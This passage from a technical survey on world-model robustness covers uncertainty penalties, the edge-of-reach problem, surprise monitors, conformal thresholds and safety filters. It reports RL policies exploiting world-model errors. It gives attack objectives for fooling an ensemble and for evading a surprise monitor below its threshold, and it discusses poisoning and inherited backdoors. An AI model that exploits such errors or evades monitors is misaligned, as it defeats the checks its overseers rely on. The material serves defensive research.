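| B, shared error | 12, 12, 13, 12, 12 | 12.2 | 0.4 | 11.8 |

A planner that only averages, like PETS, would choose B in either case. Subtracting one standard deviation puts A ahead when the models disagree, but the planner would still choose B if it subtracted less than about 0.55 standard deviations. When the models share the error, the penalty almost vanishes and B stays well ahead.

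Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, apply the penalty to every imagined step. They replace the predicted reward with

$$\tilde r(s,a) = \hat r(s,a) - \lambda\,u(s,a),$$

where $u$ estimates the model's error for action $a$ in state $s$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. They then train the policy on short rollouts, as in MBPO. Under two assumptions, the policy's value in the penalised model never exceeds its real value:

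$$J(\pi) \;\ge\; \hat J(\pi) - \lambda\,\hat U(\pi).$$

Here $\hat J$ is the value in the unpenalised model and $\hat U$ is the total discounted uncertainty along the policy's imagined rollouts. One assumption limits how much the policy's value can vary between states, and it holds whenever rewards are bounded. The other requires $u$ to be at least as large as the model's true error for every state and action, which is much harder to satisfy.

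If both hold, the trained policy's return is at least that of any other policy minus twice that other policy's penalty. The policy that collected the data should have a small penalty, so the trained policy should not be much worse than it. But the guarantee requires a severe penalty. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, $\lambda$ is 99, so misplacing 1% of the probability lowers the reward by 0.99 per step, nearly the maximum reward.

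In practice, Yu and colleagues choose $\lambda$ by hand and set $u$ to the largest spread predicted by any network in the ensemble. They acknowledge that this estimate has no theoretical guarantee. It also does not measure disagreement among the networks, which the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes as the typical basis for the penalty in such methods. *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024) notes that the MOPO researchers tried only this estimate and that others later tested alternatives.

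MOPO beat MBPO, which has an ensemble but no penalty, on 11 of 12 datasets from D4RL, a benchmark of recordings from simulated robots. On half-cheetah recordings that mixed expert and mediocre behaviour, MOPO scored 63.3 and MBPO 9.7, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and an expert 100. In another test, the recordings showed the simulated robot Ant running straight ahead, but the task was to run at an angle. MOPO earned a reward of 2,531 and MBPO 14, while the best recorded episode would have earned 2,312.

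### Ending the rollout

*MOReL* (Kidambi et al., 2020) uses four models to predict the next state and measures the largest distance between any two predictions. If this distance exceeds a threshold, the rollout moves to an artificial state called HALT, where it stays and receives a large negative reward at every further step.

In the example above, the largest gap between two scores is 10 for plan B and 1 for plan A, so a threshold of 5 would exclude only B. With the shared error, the largest gap for B is also 1, so no threshold can exclude B without also excluding A.

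HALT has a negative reward because, with a reward of zero, ending the rollout would be the best available outcome in a task where every step gives a negative reward. The advantage of a soft penalty like MOPO's is that it lets a policy take a few uncertain steps to reach a much better and more familiar situation.

Kidambi and colleagues compared their method, MOReL, with policy training in an unprotected model. The unprotected version learned well at first, but on three of four robots its real performance could drop quickly after a few hundred rounds of training. With HALT, learning stayed stable, and the value in the pessimistic model never rose far above the real value. On D4RL, MOReL averaged 64.4 and MOPO averaged 36.6.

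MOReL also has a guarantee, but it holds only if the model is provably accurate wherever the boundary allows it to operate. Agreement among the four networks does not prove that. A boundary also cannot make up for missing experience. When the hopping robot's recordings came from an untrained random policy, MOReL scored 2,354, compared with 3,642 when they came from a partly trained one.

### Does the penalty track the real error?

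A penalty helps only if it is large where the model is wrong. *COMBO* (Yu, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) tested whether MOPO's uncertainty estimate, the largest predicted spread, met this condition on two tasks that required behaviour absent from the recordings: making the half-cheetah jump and making Ant run at an angle. The estimate predicted the model's actual error poorly on both.

This fits Chua and colleagues' warning about unfamiliar inputs. But the test covered only the spread predicted by individual networks, so it isn't direct evidence about the disagreement between networks that MOReL measures.

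COMBO drops the uncertainty estimate and is pessimistic about value instead. While it trains the value function, it pushes down the estimates for imagined states and actions and pushes up those for recorded ones. An imagined situation that closely resembles the recordings receives both pushes, which roughly cancel, while an unfamiliar one receives mainly the downward push. The three methods performed as follows on tasks that differed from the recorded behaviour:

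| Task | COMBO | MOPO | MOReL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah jumping (return) | 5,309 | 4,017 | 3,229 |
| Ant running at an angle (return) | 2,777 | 2,531 | 2,660 |
| Robot arm closing a door (success) | 98.3% | 65.8% | 42.9% |

MOReL's poor result on the door task suggests that switching to ensemble disagreement as the measure of uncertainty does not solve the problem, although an overly strict threshold could also explain it. The two methods are much closer on the 12 D4RL datasets, where the task matches the recorded behaviour, with COMBO averaging about 67 and MOReL about 64.

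COMBO also criticizes how others set the strength of the penalty. Earlier work commonly chose such settings by running candidate policies in the real environment, which offline learning is meant to avoid. COMBO selects its settings from the recordings alone.

### Failure with a perfect model

If penalties work by guarding against model errors, a model without errors should need no penalty. *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Sims, Lu and colleagues, 2024) tested this by replacing the learned model with the exact simulator and changing nothing else. Every penalty based on model uncertainty then becomes zero, so the methods that use these penalties all reduce to the same algorithm. The table compares MOBILE, the strongest penalty method at the time, with RAVL, the method the paper proposes.

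| Recordings | MOBILE, learned model | MOBILE, exact simulator | RAVL, learned model | RAVL, exact simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, mediocre and expert | 112.6 | 6.1 | 110.1 | 107.2 |
| Hopper, mediocre | 106.6 | 17.2 | 90.6 | 101.6 |
| Walker, mediocre | 87.7 | 7.2 | 86.3 | 101.2 |
| Half-cheetah, mediocre and expert | 108.2 | 84.9 | 102.1 | 109.3 |
| Half-cheetah, mediocre | 74.6 | 72.2 | 78.7 | 76.4 |

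When the methods used the perfect model, scores fell by 84% or more on five of the nine datasets, but barely changed on two of the three half-cheetah datasets. Sims and colleagues describe the methods as failing completely, which is true of those five datasets but not of these two.

The cause lies in the short rollouts. Most of these methods learn the value $Q(s,a)$ of taking action $a$ in state $s$ with the update

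$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow r + \gamma\, Q(s', \pi(s')),$$

where $s'$ is the next state. Suppose the recordings cover the first 20 metres of a corridor, and each rollout lasts five steps of at most a metre. The agent can reach the 24.5-metre mark only on the fifth step, when the rollout ends. The update uses the value of being there to judge earlier states, but it never corrects that value, because no rollout continues from that point. If the initial guess is too high, the policy heads for the far end of the corridor, and the overestimate spreads to every state on the way. Sims and colleagues call such places edge-of-reach states.

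Two checks support this account. Without a penalty, the estimated values grew so large that only predicted rewards of around 100 million could explain them, but the predicted rewards stayed below 10. In a simple two-dimensional task, replacing the agent's value estimates at edge-of-reach states with the correct ones solved the problem, even though these made up only 0.4% of the states in training.

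Ordinary penalties on model error seem to help by accident, lowering the values of most edge-of-reach states because these lie far from the recordings, where models disagree more. RAVL addresses the problem directly by training an ensemble of value functions and using the lowest estimate in each update.

The result does not show that model errors are harmless, because the learned models for these benchmarks are already very accurate, as Sims and colleagues point out. They suggest combining RAVL with an uncertainty penalty when the model is less accurate. Robot video models are much less accurate, as the failed-grasp tests by Zhao and colleagues showed. A planner such as PETS has no value function, so it cannot suffer from the edge-of-reach problem, but it can still exploit model errors.

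### The price of pessimism

A penalty for uncertainty can keep an agent from unfamiliar actions that would have worked, and it can lower performance even when the recordings include excellent behaviour. On the hopper data with expert episodes, MOPO scored 23.7, compared with 56.0 for MBPO without a penalty and 111.9 for a policy that imitated the recordings. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) also says that MOPO often fails to recover expert-level performance even when the data contain it.

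An alternative to lowering rewards is to limit where the agent uses the model. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) extends MBPO by estimating where the model is reliable and adapting the rollouts accordingly. The policy then learns less from unreliable predictions, without learning that unfamiliar regions are bad.

A developer could also train a policy with memory to do well on average across the ensemble and to work out, during use, which member describes the world best. In the example above, such a policy might begin plan B and switch to A if the early results matched the two models that gave B low scores. This approach avoids rejecting B just because the models disagree, but it only works if the agent can undo its first step. The approach also fails if all the models share the same error.

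Pessimism remains common in recent work. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) uses a MOPO-style penalty to train policies for real robots. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ends rollouts in regions where the model is uncertain and shows that this amounts to planning in a MOReL-style model, but without MOReL's large negative reward.

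### An attacker who can see every member

The experiments described so far involved no attacker. An attacker with white-box access to the whole ensemble can include the penalty in the objective. To make a planner choose a harmful plan $a^\dagger$, the attacker looks for a change $\delta$ to the camera image $x$ that solves

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon}\; \operatorname{mean}_i \hat J_i(a^\dagger; x+\delta) \;-\; \lambda\,\operatorname{sd}_i \hat J_i(a^\dagger; x+\delta),$$

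where $\hat J_i$ is the score from member $i$. A successful attack makes the plan look good to all the models and makes them agree about it. With five members, each step of the optimisation takes about five times as much computation, but the method stays the same. Switching between members at random doesn't prevent this either, because the attacker can optimise the average result.

An ensemble could still help against an attacker who knows only one member, since the altered image would also have to fool the others. It helps less if attacks transfer easily between models, and they often transferred between the separately trained agents that Zhang and colleagues tested. Members of an ensemble are even more alike than those agents, because they also share their training data.

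Many latent world models would have a further weakness if they used an ensemble of predictors. If the predictors share an encoder, a single altered image gives all of them a false latent state. Their predictions may then agree closely, because the false state can resemble those seen in training. TD-MPC2 has several value functions that share an encoder, and the optimised patch by Duan and colleagues still eliminated almost all of its score on a running task. This did not test pessimism, though, because TD-MPC2's standard planner does not penalise disagreement among the value functions.

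Poisoned data can also affect the whole ensemble. If an attacker alters a tenth of the recordings and each member trains on a random resample of them, about a tenth of every member's training data will be altered, and all the members can learn the same false outcome. Wang and colleagues list shared data among the causes of joint failure. Training each member on recordings from a different supplier would limit a dishonest supplier's influence to one member, but every member would have less data to learn from.

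The best direct test would give an attacker full knowledge of the ensemble's members and the uncertainty penalty, then measure how often the planner still chose a harmful plan.

### Ensembles of large video models

The early ensembles needed little compute by today's standards. Each member of ME-TRPO's ensemble had two hidden layers of 1,024 units. A complete run on a single graphics processor still took about ten hours for the Swimmer task and more than four days for Ant, and most of that time went to training the ensemble.

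Training five independent copies of a large video model would take about five times the computing power of training one, and few developers train even one from scratch. An ensemble also needs more computation at run time, because every member has to predict the outcome of every candidate plan. The V-JEPA 2 planner, which needs 16 seconds per action with one model, would need 80 seconds with five models of the same size, or five times the hardware to keep the same speed.

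A developer can save most of the training compute by fine-tuning several copies of one published model. But these copies start with the same errors, and they may all inherit a backdoor that survives fine-tuning, like the one Riaño and colleagues planted. A developer can also train several small prediction layers on top of one large shared network, but none of the layers can use information that the shared network discards.

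Spieler and Behnke use a single world model with an ensemble of value functions. For each imagined step, their planner calculates

$$u = \operatorname{mean}(\hat q_1,\dots,\hat q_M)\cdot \operatorname{sd}(\hat q_1,\dots,\hat q_M),$$

where each $\hat q$ is one function's estimate of future reward, and subtracts 1% of $u$ from the plan's score. If the estimates average 100 with a standard deviation of 6, the penalty is 6. Multiplying by the mean adapts the penalty to tasks with different reward scales, but it assumes that values are positive. With a negative mean, the planner would favour plans on which the estimates disagree.

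The method is fast mainly because the planner considers few plans. Its main version evaluates the world model 15 times per action, compared with 9,216 for the standard TD-MPC2 planner. The value functions add little computation, but they measure only uncertainty about future reward. If the single predictor wrongly predicts that the gripper is holding a cup, all the value functions evaluate that incorrect state, and they may well all assign it similarly high values.

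## Can a running system tell when its world model is wrong?

A system with a single world model can't check it against other models, but it can compare the model's predictions with what happens next. If the model predicts that a cup will slide two centimetres and the next camera image shows the cup on its side, then the model, the camera or the system's latent state must be wrong. Researchers use the term "surprise" for the gap between a prediction and the sensor readings that follow. A system can raise an alarm when surprise is high, but the alarm helps only if there is still time to respond and a safe way to do so.

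### Surprise and its delay

In a recurrent state-space model such as Dreamer's, surprise is the divergence between the prior $p$ and the posterior $q$, which takes the new observation into account:

$$S_t = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z_t \mid h_t, x_t)\,\|\,p(z_t \mid h_t)\big).$$

Suppose $z_t$ is just the cup's position in centimetres and both distributions are normal. If the prior is centred on 10 and the posterior on 13, each with a standard deviation of 1, the surprise is 4.5. If the prior had a standard deviation of 3, the surprise would be only about 1.2, because the wider prior makes an error of that size less unlikely.

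The formula needs the observation $x_t$, which shows the result of an action the robot has already taken. Surprise can therefore reveal a broken camera before the next action, but it can't prevent the push that knocked over the cup. To prevent a bad action, a monitor has to rely on the model's uncertainty about its prediction.

Surprise also doesn't show what caused it. A dirty lens and a child running into the road both produce images that a driving model did not predict, but the car should ignore the first and brake for the second.

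### Ignoring faulty sensors

Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues (2026), in *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition*, used surprise to decide which sensors a DreamerV3 agent should ignore. At each time step, the method works as follows:

1. The agent encodes each sensor's reading separately and computes its surprise.
2. It ranks the sensors from most to least surprising.
3. It removes them one at a time in that order and recomputes the surprise of the rest.
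4. It acts on the latent state with the lowest surprise.

During training, the researchers randomly hid some of the sensors so that a missing reading would not itself cause surprise. With seven sensors, ranking them needs only about 14 evaluations and performed about as well as trying all 128 combinations.

The researchers tested the agent in the driving simulator CARLA, where it had to handle a stop sign, a right turn and a four-lane road. They corrupted up to five of its inputs with noise, glare, unstable brightness or delays, and always left at least one intact. As more inputs failed, the ordinary agent's score often fell to zero or below, while the agent that used surprise usually lost much less. The method also performed best under faults in Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated navigation tasks that penalise collisions.

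Every agent did worse when images arrived late. A delayed image accurately shows the recent past, so it may be harder to recognize as faulty than a noisy one. In the driving tests, the agent also had an advantage that a real car would lack, because several of its inputs were bird's-eye maps drawn by the simulator.

An agent with only one camera can't switch to another, so the method measures how badly the model reconstructs the image and flags the image if the error is more than five standard deviations above normal. It then tries to clean the flagged image. If that fails, the agent ignores the image and continues from the model's prior alone, as in an imagined rollout.

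An appendix to *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* compares two other ways to decide which images to reject. One uses surprise, and the other uses a classifier trained on 200,000 images with and without Gaussian noise, a standard way of randomly altering pixels. The table shows driving scores on the four-lane road when three quarters of the images were corrupted.

| Corruption | Trained classifier | Surprise |
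|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 572 | 242 |
| Blocked parts of the image | 484 | 276 |
| Colour fringes | −188 | 106 |
| Unstable brightness or contrast | −466 | 72 |
| Glare | −578 | 100 |

The classifier did well on the noise it was trained to recognise and on blocked images, but failed badly on the other three faults. Surprise required no examples of faults and gave a positive average score on all five. However, the scores varied widely between runs, and using surprise did not make the agent drive well.

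The researchers also tested the idea on Cosmos-Predict 2.5. They corrupted 75% of a video of a robot pouring a drink, then rejected frames that differed too much from the model's predictions. The average quality score of the generated video rose from 0.755 to 0.810. This score measures how clear, smooth and consistent the video looks. The test did not include a robot acting on the generated video.

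All of these tests used noise and sensor faults. None included an attacker who optimised the images to mislead the agent without triggering the alarm.

### Calibrated confidence

Surprise depends on the model's predicted uncertainty, so it will be high too often if the model is overconfident and too rarely if it is underconfident. A model is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match how often the predicted events happen. If it predicts an 80% chance of success for each of 100 grasps, about 80 should succeed. If only 55 do, the model is overconfident.

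Calibration alone doesn't make a model useful. If 80% of all grasps succeed, a model that predicts an 80% chance of success for every grasp is perfectly calibrated but gives a planner no basis for choosing among them.

*Calibrated Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2019) proposes correcting the model's predicted probabilities after training. The method compares predictions with outcomes in data not used for training, and learns a function that converts the predicted probabilities into the observed frequencies. If events that the model rates at 90% happen only 70% of the time, the function changes 90% to 70%.

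Malik and colleagues tested this correction on orders for 100 perishable products, using sales records from an Ecuadorian supermarket chain. With the uncorrected model, the planner ordered too little, wasting 1.0% of the stock and leaving shortages of 5.4%. After the correction, waste rose to 2.2% but shortages fell to 2.8%, and the total number of wasted and missing units fell by about 18%. With the same kind of correction, a version of the PETS planner needed half as much experience on the half-cheetah task. Malik and colleagues note that an uncalibrated model can still work well if it ranks the actions correctly.

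A video model needs a separate confidence estimate for each part of an image, since it may predict the table correctly and the cup wrongly. In *World Models That Know When They Don't Know*, Mei, Yin and colleagues (2025) added a small network that produces these estimates with less computation than an ensemble. For each small part of the predicted latent frame, the network estimates the probability that the error is below a chosen limit. Its training loss is the squared difference between this probability and the outcome, which is lowest when the probabilities are correct.

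On DROID, a large set of robot recordings, confidence and accuracy differed by 7.3 percentage points on average. The researchers then trained on another dataset and recorded 50 runs on a real robot arm in which the background, lighting, clutter, target object or gripper attachment was unfamiliar. The average difference was 10.0 points, so the estimates remained fairly well calibrated. In one example, the model generated a green object in the gripper that wasn't there, and the network marked that area as uncertain.

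However, the confidence estimates were only weakly related to the size of the error, with a correlation of −0.15 on DROID. Much of a robot video is still background, which is easy to predict, so the average calibration may look better than the calibration for moving objects. Mei and colleagues state that their theoretical guarantee holds only within the training distribution. They did not test whether a planner makes safer choices with the confidence estimates.

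### A threshold with a guarantee

A monitor needs a threshold at which to raise the alarm. Conformal prediction sets one from past errors and guarantees how often new errors will stay below it, even if the model is poor. To predict where a cup will stop after a push, it works like this:

1. Collect 99 pushes that the model did not see in training.
2. Measure the distance between the predicted and actual position of the cup for each push.
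3. Sort the 99 errors and take the 90th smallest, say 4 centimetres.
4. For each new push, draw a circle with a radius of 4 centimetres around the predicted position.

The circle will contain the cup at least 90% of the time. This percentage is called the coverage. In general, for $n$ recorded cases and an allowed error rate $\alpha$, the threshold is the error with rank $\lceil (1-\alpha)(n+1) \rceil$. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) uses the same procedure to limit how far a latent state may depart from the model's prediction.

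The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which means the new case could just as well have been any of the recorded ones. If so, the new error is equally likely to take any of the 100 possible ranks, so it has a 90% chance of being no larger than the 90th smallest recorded error.

The 90% is an average over possible sets of recordings. With 99 recorded pushes, a particular set will typically give coverage between 87% and 93%. The 90% is also an average over easy and hard cases. If 90% of the recorded pushes are slow, and the circle contains the cup in 95% of the slow pushes but only 45% of the fast ones, the overall coverage is still 90%.

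### How the guarantee fails

Exchangeability can fail in three ways. One is distribution shift, where the new errors come from a different distribution than the recorded ones. If someone waxes the table, every push may produce a larger error, and the old threshold will be too low.

An attacker breaks exchangeability by choosing the new case deliberately. Someone who knows the monitor's threshold $\tau$ can look for the most harmful image that stays below it:

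$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(x_t+\delta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z_t \mid h_t, x_t+\delta)\,\|\,p(z_t \mid h_t)\big) \le \tau.$$

The attack can also be gradual. If the monitor tolerates a shift of 3 millimetres per image, 30 altered images could move the cup's apparent position by 9 centimetres. Each new prediction starts from the corrupted latent state, so the predictions follow the false position and the monitor may never detect the accumulated error.

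Liu and colleagues use the term "predictive safety illusion" for a confident but wrong prediction that makes a dangerous action look safe. They list calibration under attack as a security goal for world models. Conformal prediction does not provide this calibration because it assumes that an error's rank is random, which is no longer true when an attacker chooses the error.

A planner can break the guarantee even without an attack or any change in the model or environment. If the planner in the cup example chooses fast pushes 60% of the time, coverage drops from 90% to 65% because the planner is selecting more of the cases that the model predicts badly.

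*Calibrated for Which Policy?* (Mittal and Gupta, 2026) measured this effect using 192 recorded movements of a real robot arm and a published version of DINO-WM. The calibration cases came mostly from small movements and the test cases mostly from large ones, for which the model's errors were greater. When the difference between the two sets was greatest, actual coverage was 55.0% instead of the nominal 90%.

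They restored it by giving each recorded case a weight:

$$w(s,a) = \frac{d_{\text{new}}(s)}{d_{\text{old}}(s)} \cdot \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)}.$$

The first fraction is how much more often the new policy reaches state $s$, and the second is how much more often it takes action $a$ there. In the cup example, each fast push would count six times, because the planner chooses fast pushes 60% of the time instead of 10%. With weights learned from data, coverage in the robot experiment returned to 90.9%.

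Under the strongest shift, the correction left 500 calibration samples with only as much information as 73 equally weighted ones. Capping the weights at 5 reduced this loss of information but lowered coverage to 83.8%. If the distribution implied by the estimated weights puts a share $d$ of the probability in the wrong place, the guaranteed coverage falls by at most $d$.

Mittal and Gupta created the shift by resampling recordings, so their experiment did not include an actual planner. They also knew that the two sets differed only in movement size. A real planner may choose actions that nobody recorded, and weighting the recorded examples can't correct for those. The method also assumes that the same action in the same state still has the same range of outcomes, so it can't correct for the waxed table.

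Another approach is to generate calibration data for the new conditions. *When Environments Shift* (2026) does this with a generative model that takes a description of the environment as input. The paper reports reliable coverage in a simulator, including in environments absent from training. It leaves to future work cases where other agents react to the planner, as drivers do when a car pulls out.

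### False alarms on a real robot

In *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*, Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026) tested a conformal monitor on recordings of a two-armed robot plugging in cables in a data centre. A technician more than 7,000 miles away controlled the robot. The main failure was dropping a cable.

The researchers trained a small world model only on successful runs. At each step, a monitor averages the model's predicted uncertainty. It smooths these averages over 50 steps and records the highest smoothed value in the run. It raises an alarm if this value exceeds a threshold calibrated on other successful runs. Consecutive steps are too closely related to be exchangeable, so the researchers treated each run as a single case.

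The monitor that used predicted uncertainty flagged 95.1% of the failed runs and wrongly flagged 12.1% of the successful ones. A monitor that instead used the difference between the prediction and the next observation caught only 87.5% of failures, with about as many false alarms. Predicted uncertainty is also available before the outcome. In one run, it rose quickly before the robot dropped the cable.

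These figures come from nine failed runs and 14 successful ones, which the researchers repeatedly divided between calibration and testing. With seven runs for calibration, conformal prediction can't guarantee a false-alarm rate below one in eight, no matter how high the threshold is. It also doesn't guarantee that the monitor will catch any failures, because the threshold depends only on successful runs.

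The false-alarm rate would be a problem in daily use. If one run in 100 fails, 1,000 runs will produce about 10 real alarms and 120 false ones. Operators may start to ignore alarms if so many are false. Uncertainty also rose during harmless but unusual events, such as abandoned attempts to grasp a cable. Ward and colleagues warn that a new background colour could also set off the monitor, and that the threshold may need adjusting as the hardware wears or the surroundings change.

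### Filters that act before the alarm

An alarm is of little use if the robot has no safe action left when it sounds. A safety filter looks ahead, blocks actions that could lead to such a situation and replaces them with actions from a fallback policy. To do this in latent space, the filter uses a safety value:

$$V(z_t) = \min\Big\{\ell(z_t),\; \max_{a} V(\hat z_{t+1})\Big\}.$$

Here $\ell(z_t)$ is negative if the latent state represents a failure, such as a fallen block, and $\hat z_{t+1}$ is the state the model predicts after action $a$. The value $V$ measures how close the robot will come to failure even if it acts as safely as possible from now on. If $V$ is negative, the model predicts that failure is unavoidable.

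This filter inherits the errors of its world model. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives an example in which a simulated car drives into a hazard that was missing from the training data. The model predicts that the car will jump to a safe place, so the filter allows the action.

Seo and colleagues therefore treat unfamiliar predictions as failures. They train an ensemble of small networks to predict the next latent state and use its disagreement $u$ as a measure of uncertainty. The filter then replaces $\ell(z)$ with

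$$\min\{\ell(z),\; \kappa(\epsilon - u)\},$$

where $\kappa$ is a positive constant. The result is negative whenever the uncertainty exceeds $\epsilon$, a threshold they set by conformal prediction. In a simple driving test, raising the threshold by 0.3 reduced the share of unsafe states that the filter recognised from 95% to 43%.

The researchers then tested the filter on a simulated robot arm that had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping the top one. The table shows results over 1,000 trials.

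| Filter | Safe success | Failure | Unfinished | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Blocks known failures | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Also blocks unfamiliar predictions | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| The same, with a simpler uncertainty measure | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

Blocking unfamiliar predictions reduced failures by a third compared with blocking only known ones, but the filter replaced about five times as many actions. With the simpler measure of uncertainty, the filter led to the fewest failures, but it was so cautious that the robot finished safely less often than with no filter.

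The researchers also ran the filter on a real robot arm playing Jenga, a game in which players remove blocks from a tower without toppling it. They trained the world model on 720 recordings, 90 of which showed failures. They replayed 50 sequences of actions that had knocked the tower over and let the filter replace any action it classified as unsafe. The tower fell less often than with a filter that blocked only known failures. When a person controlled the arm, the filter allowed careful tilting and pulling but intervened when the movements became erratic.

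The conformal guarantee in this system covers only familiar data. It limits how often the filter will mistake a familiar run for an unfamiliar one, but not how often it will miss a dangerous action. Seo and colleagues also point out that a model can be wrong in familiar situations, where the ensemble gives no warning.

### When stopping is not safe

For a robot arm on a table, the simplest response to an alarm is to stop. This is usually safe, although an arm that stops halfway through pulling out a Jenga block may still bring down the tower. A car that stops in the fast lane creates a new danger, and an aircraft can't stop in the air. Cars and aircraft therefore have to keep acting after they detect that their world model is unreliable.

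Zollicoffer and colleagues suggest that a car with a failed sensor could pull over while the world model keeps track of the situation. But if the car's only camera has failed, the car has to pull over using predictions that it can't correct with new images. At 30 metres per second, it travels 90 metres in three seconds, and the model can't predict a vehicle that appears after the camera fails.

The timing of the alarm also matters. A car travelling at 30 metres per second and braking at 6 metres per second squared needs 75 metres to stop, and each second of delay adds another 30. If a monitor detects that the world model is wrong about an obstacle only when it is 60 metres away, the alarm may come too late to prevent a collision.

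The fallback policy can also fail for the same reason as the main one. Seo and colleagues trained theirs inside the world model, and they assume that the robot starts in a familiar, safe state and that no unknown disturbance occurs. If someone bumps the table and puts the robot in an unfamiliar state, the monitor may detect the change, but the fallback policy has had no relevant training. A simpler controller that doesn't use the world model, such as an emergency brake with its own distance sensor, would not share this weakness, though it would still need a way to detect when braking is the wrong response.

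## Can training make the world model itself more robust?

Ensembles, penalties and monitors limit the damage from a world model's errors but don't correct them. Developers can also try to remove the errors by changing the model's training data or objective.

### Trying the exploit in reality

The most direct way to fix a world-model error that a policy exploits is to run the policy in the real world and train the model on the result. In *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL*, Amigo, Khorrambakht and colleagues (2026) did this with a humanoid robot that had to grasp a box by its handle and lift it. They trained policies entirely inside a world model and looked for ones that scored well only because the model or its predicted rewards were wrong. They then ran these policies on the real robot and fine-tuned the model on recordings of what happened. People also explored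 the model's predictions through a virtual-reality headset to find situations it predicted badly.

Seven rounds of this work supplied 4.4 of the 20.9 hours of training data. A policy trained in the final model then did the task on the real robot without practicing on it first. The paper's two ablation experiments removed other parts of the method, so they don't show how much the seven rounds contributed.

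This kind of correction fixes the model's errors only after the optimiser has exploited them. Suppose a model overrates ten bad plans by different amounts. The optimiser picks the most overrated one, the robot tries it, and the new data correct that error. In the next round the optimiser picks the second most overrated plan. The largest remaining error gets smaller each round, but the robot has to carry out a bad plan each time, and retraining may create new errors elsewhere. Nobody knows in advance how many rounds the model needs. Many failed grasps are acceptable for a robot arm, but repeated late braking is too dangerous in a car.

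The optimiser can also exploit the model's errors between rounds. *PlayWorld* (2026), which trains robot policies in a learned video model, reports that continued optimisation can gradually push a policy towards these errors, so that its predicted success rises while its real success falls. The paper recommends stopping when results on the real robot stop improving, or keeping the policy close to the one it started from.

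### Choosing where to collect data

A developer can also look for a world model's weak spots before any policy exploits them. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (Rigter, Jiang and Posner, 2023) presents WAKER, a method for doing this when the model has to work in many variants of an environment, such as terrains of different steepness. The developer doesn't yet know the task, so the aim is a model that can be used to train a good policy for any later task.

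The method rests on a version of the simulation lemma. Regret is the difference between the value of the best possible policy and that of the policy trained in the model. If $\epsilon_e$ is the model's average error in environment $e$ while an agent deliberately seeks out errors, then for rewards between 0 and 1

$$\text{regret} \;\le\; \frac{4\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\max_e \epsilon_e.$$

The world model's largest error in any environment sets an upper limit on the regret in all of them. With a discount factor of 0.99, an error of 1% gives a limit of 396, although the highest possible total reward is only 100. Reducing the largest error lowers this limit, but at realistic error rates the limit is too high to provide a useful guarantee.

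WAKER can't measure the true error, so it estimates it from the disagreement in an ensemble. It picks a random environment for a fifth of the episodes and otherwise favours environments with high disagreement. The researchers tested the resulting policies in 100 random environments and averaged the ten worst results:

| Task | Random environments | WAKER | Hardest environment only |
|---|---|---|---|
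| Sorting blocks | 0.40 | 0.71 | 0.24 |
| Sorting blocks with a car | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.04 |
| Walking on rough terrain | 749 | 818 | 543 |
| Hopping on rough terrain | 279 | 342 | 223 |
| Standing on rough terrain (hopping robot) | 662 | 640 | 507 |

Average performance over all 100 environments stayed the same or improved. When there was one more block than in any training environment, WAKER scored an average of 0.53 over three block-moving tasks, compared with 0.33 for random choice. Training only in the hardest environment worked badly, since the model also needs to be accurate in the easier ones.

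WAKER requires training environments that the developer can vary at will, which is possible in a simulator but not on a public road. It also depends on good exploration. When the agent moved at random, it scored close to zero at sorting blocks, regardless of how the environments were chosen. WAKER also doesn't direct data collection toward correcting errors that all members of the ensemble share.

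### A game against a pessimistic model

When no new data are available, training can prepare the policy for the worst model that the existing data allow. The theory for this is the robust Markov decision process, which treats the problem as a game between two players. One chooses a policy $\pi$, and the other chooses the dynamics $\hat T$ from a set $\mathcal{M}$ to make that policy do as badly as possible:

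$$\max_{\pi}\; \min_{\hat T \in \mathcal{M}}\; V(\pi, \hat T).$$

If the set contains the real dynamics, the policy's real value can't be lower than its value in this game. A larger set is more likely to contain the real dynamics, but it also makes more policies look bad.

RAMBO, which Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2022) introduced in *RAMBO-RL*, applies this idea to offline learning. Its set contains the models that fit the recordings about as well as the best-fitting one. In practice it alternates between improving the policy and training the model to minimise

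$$\lambda\,V(\pi,\hat T) \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}\big[\log \hat T(s', r \mid s, a)\big].$$

The first term, which has a small weight $\lambda$, lowers the policy's predicted value where the recordings allow it, and the second keeps the model accurate on the recorded steps. If a robot has recordings only of slow pushes against a cup, the model still has to predict slow pushes correctly but can learn to predict that fast ones knock the cup over. MOPO and MOReL discourage such unrecorded actions by lowering the reward, whereas RAMBO changes the predicted outcome and needs no uncertainty estimate.

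RAMBO averaged 68.9 on 12 D4RL datasets, compared with 57.9 for the same method without adversarial training. The researchers had chosen the settings partly by testing policies in the simulator. When they chose the settings from the recorded data alone, RAMBO averaged 65.5.

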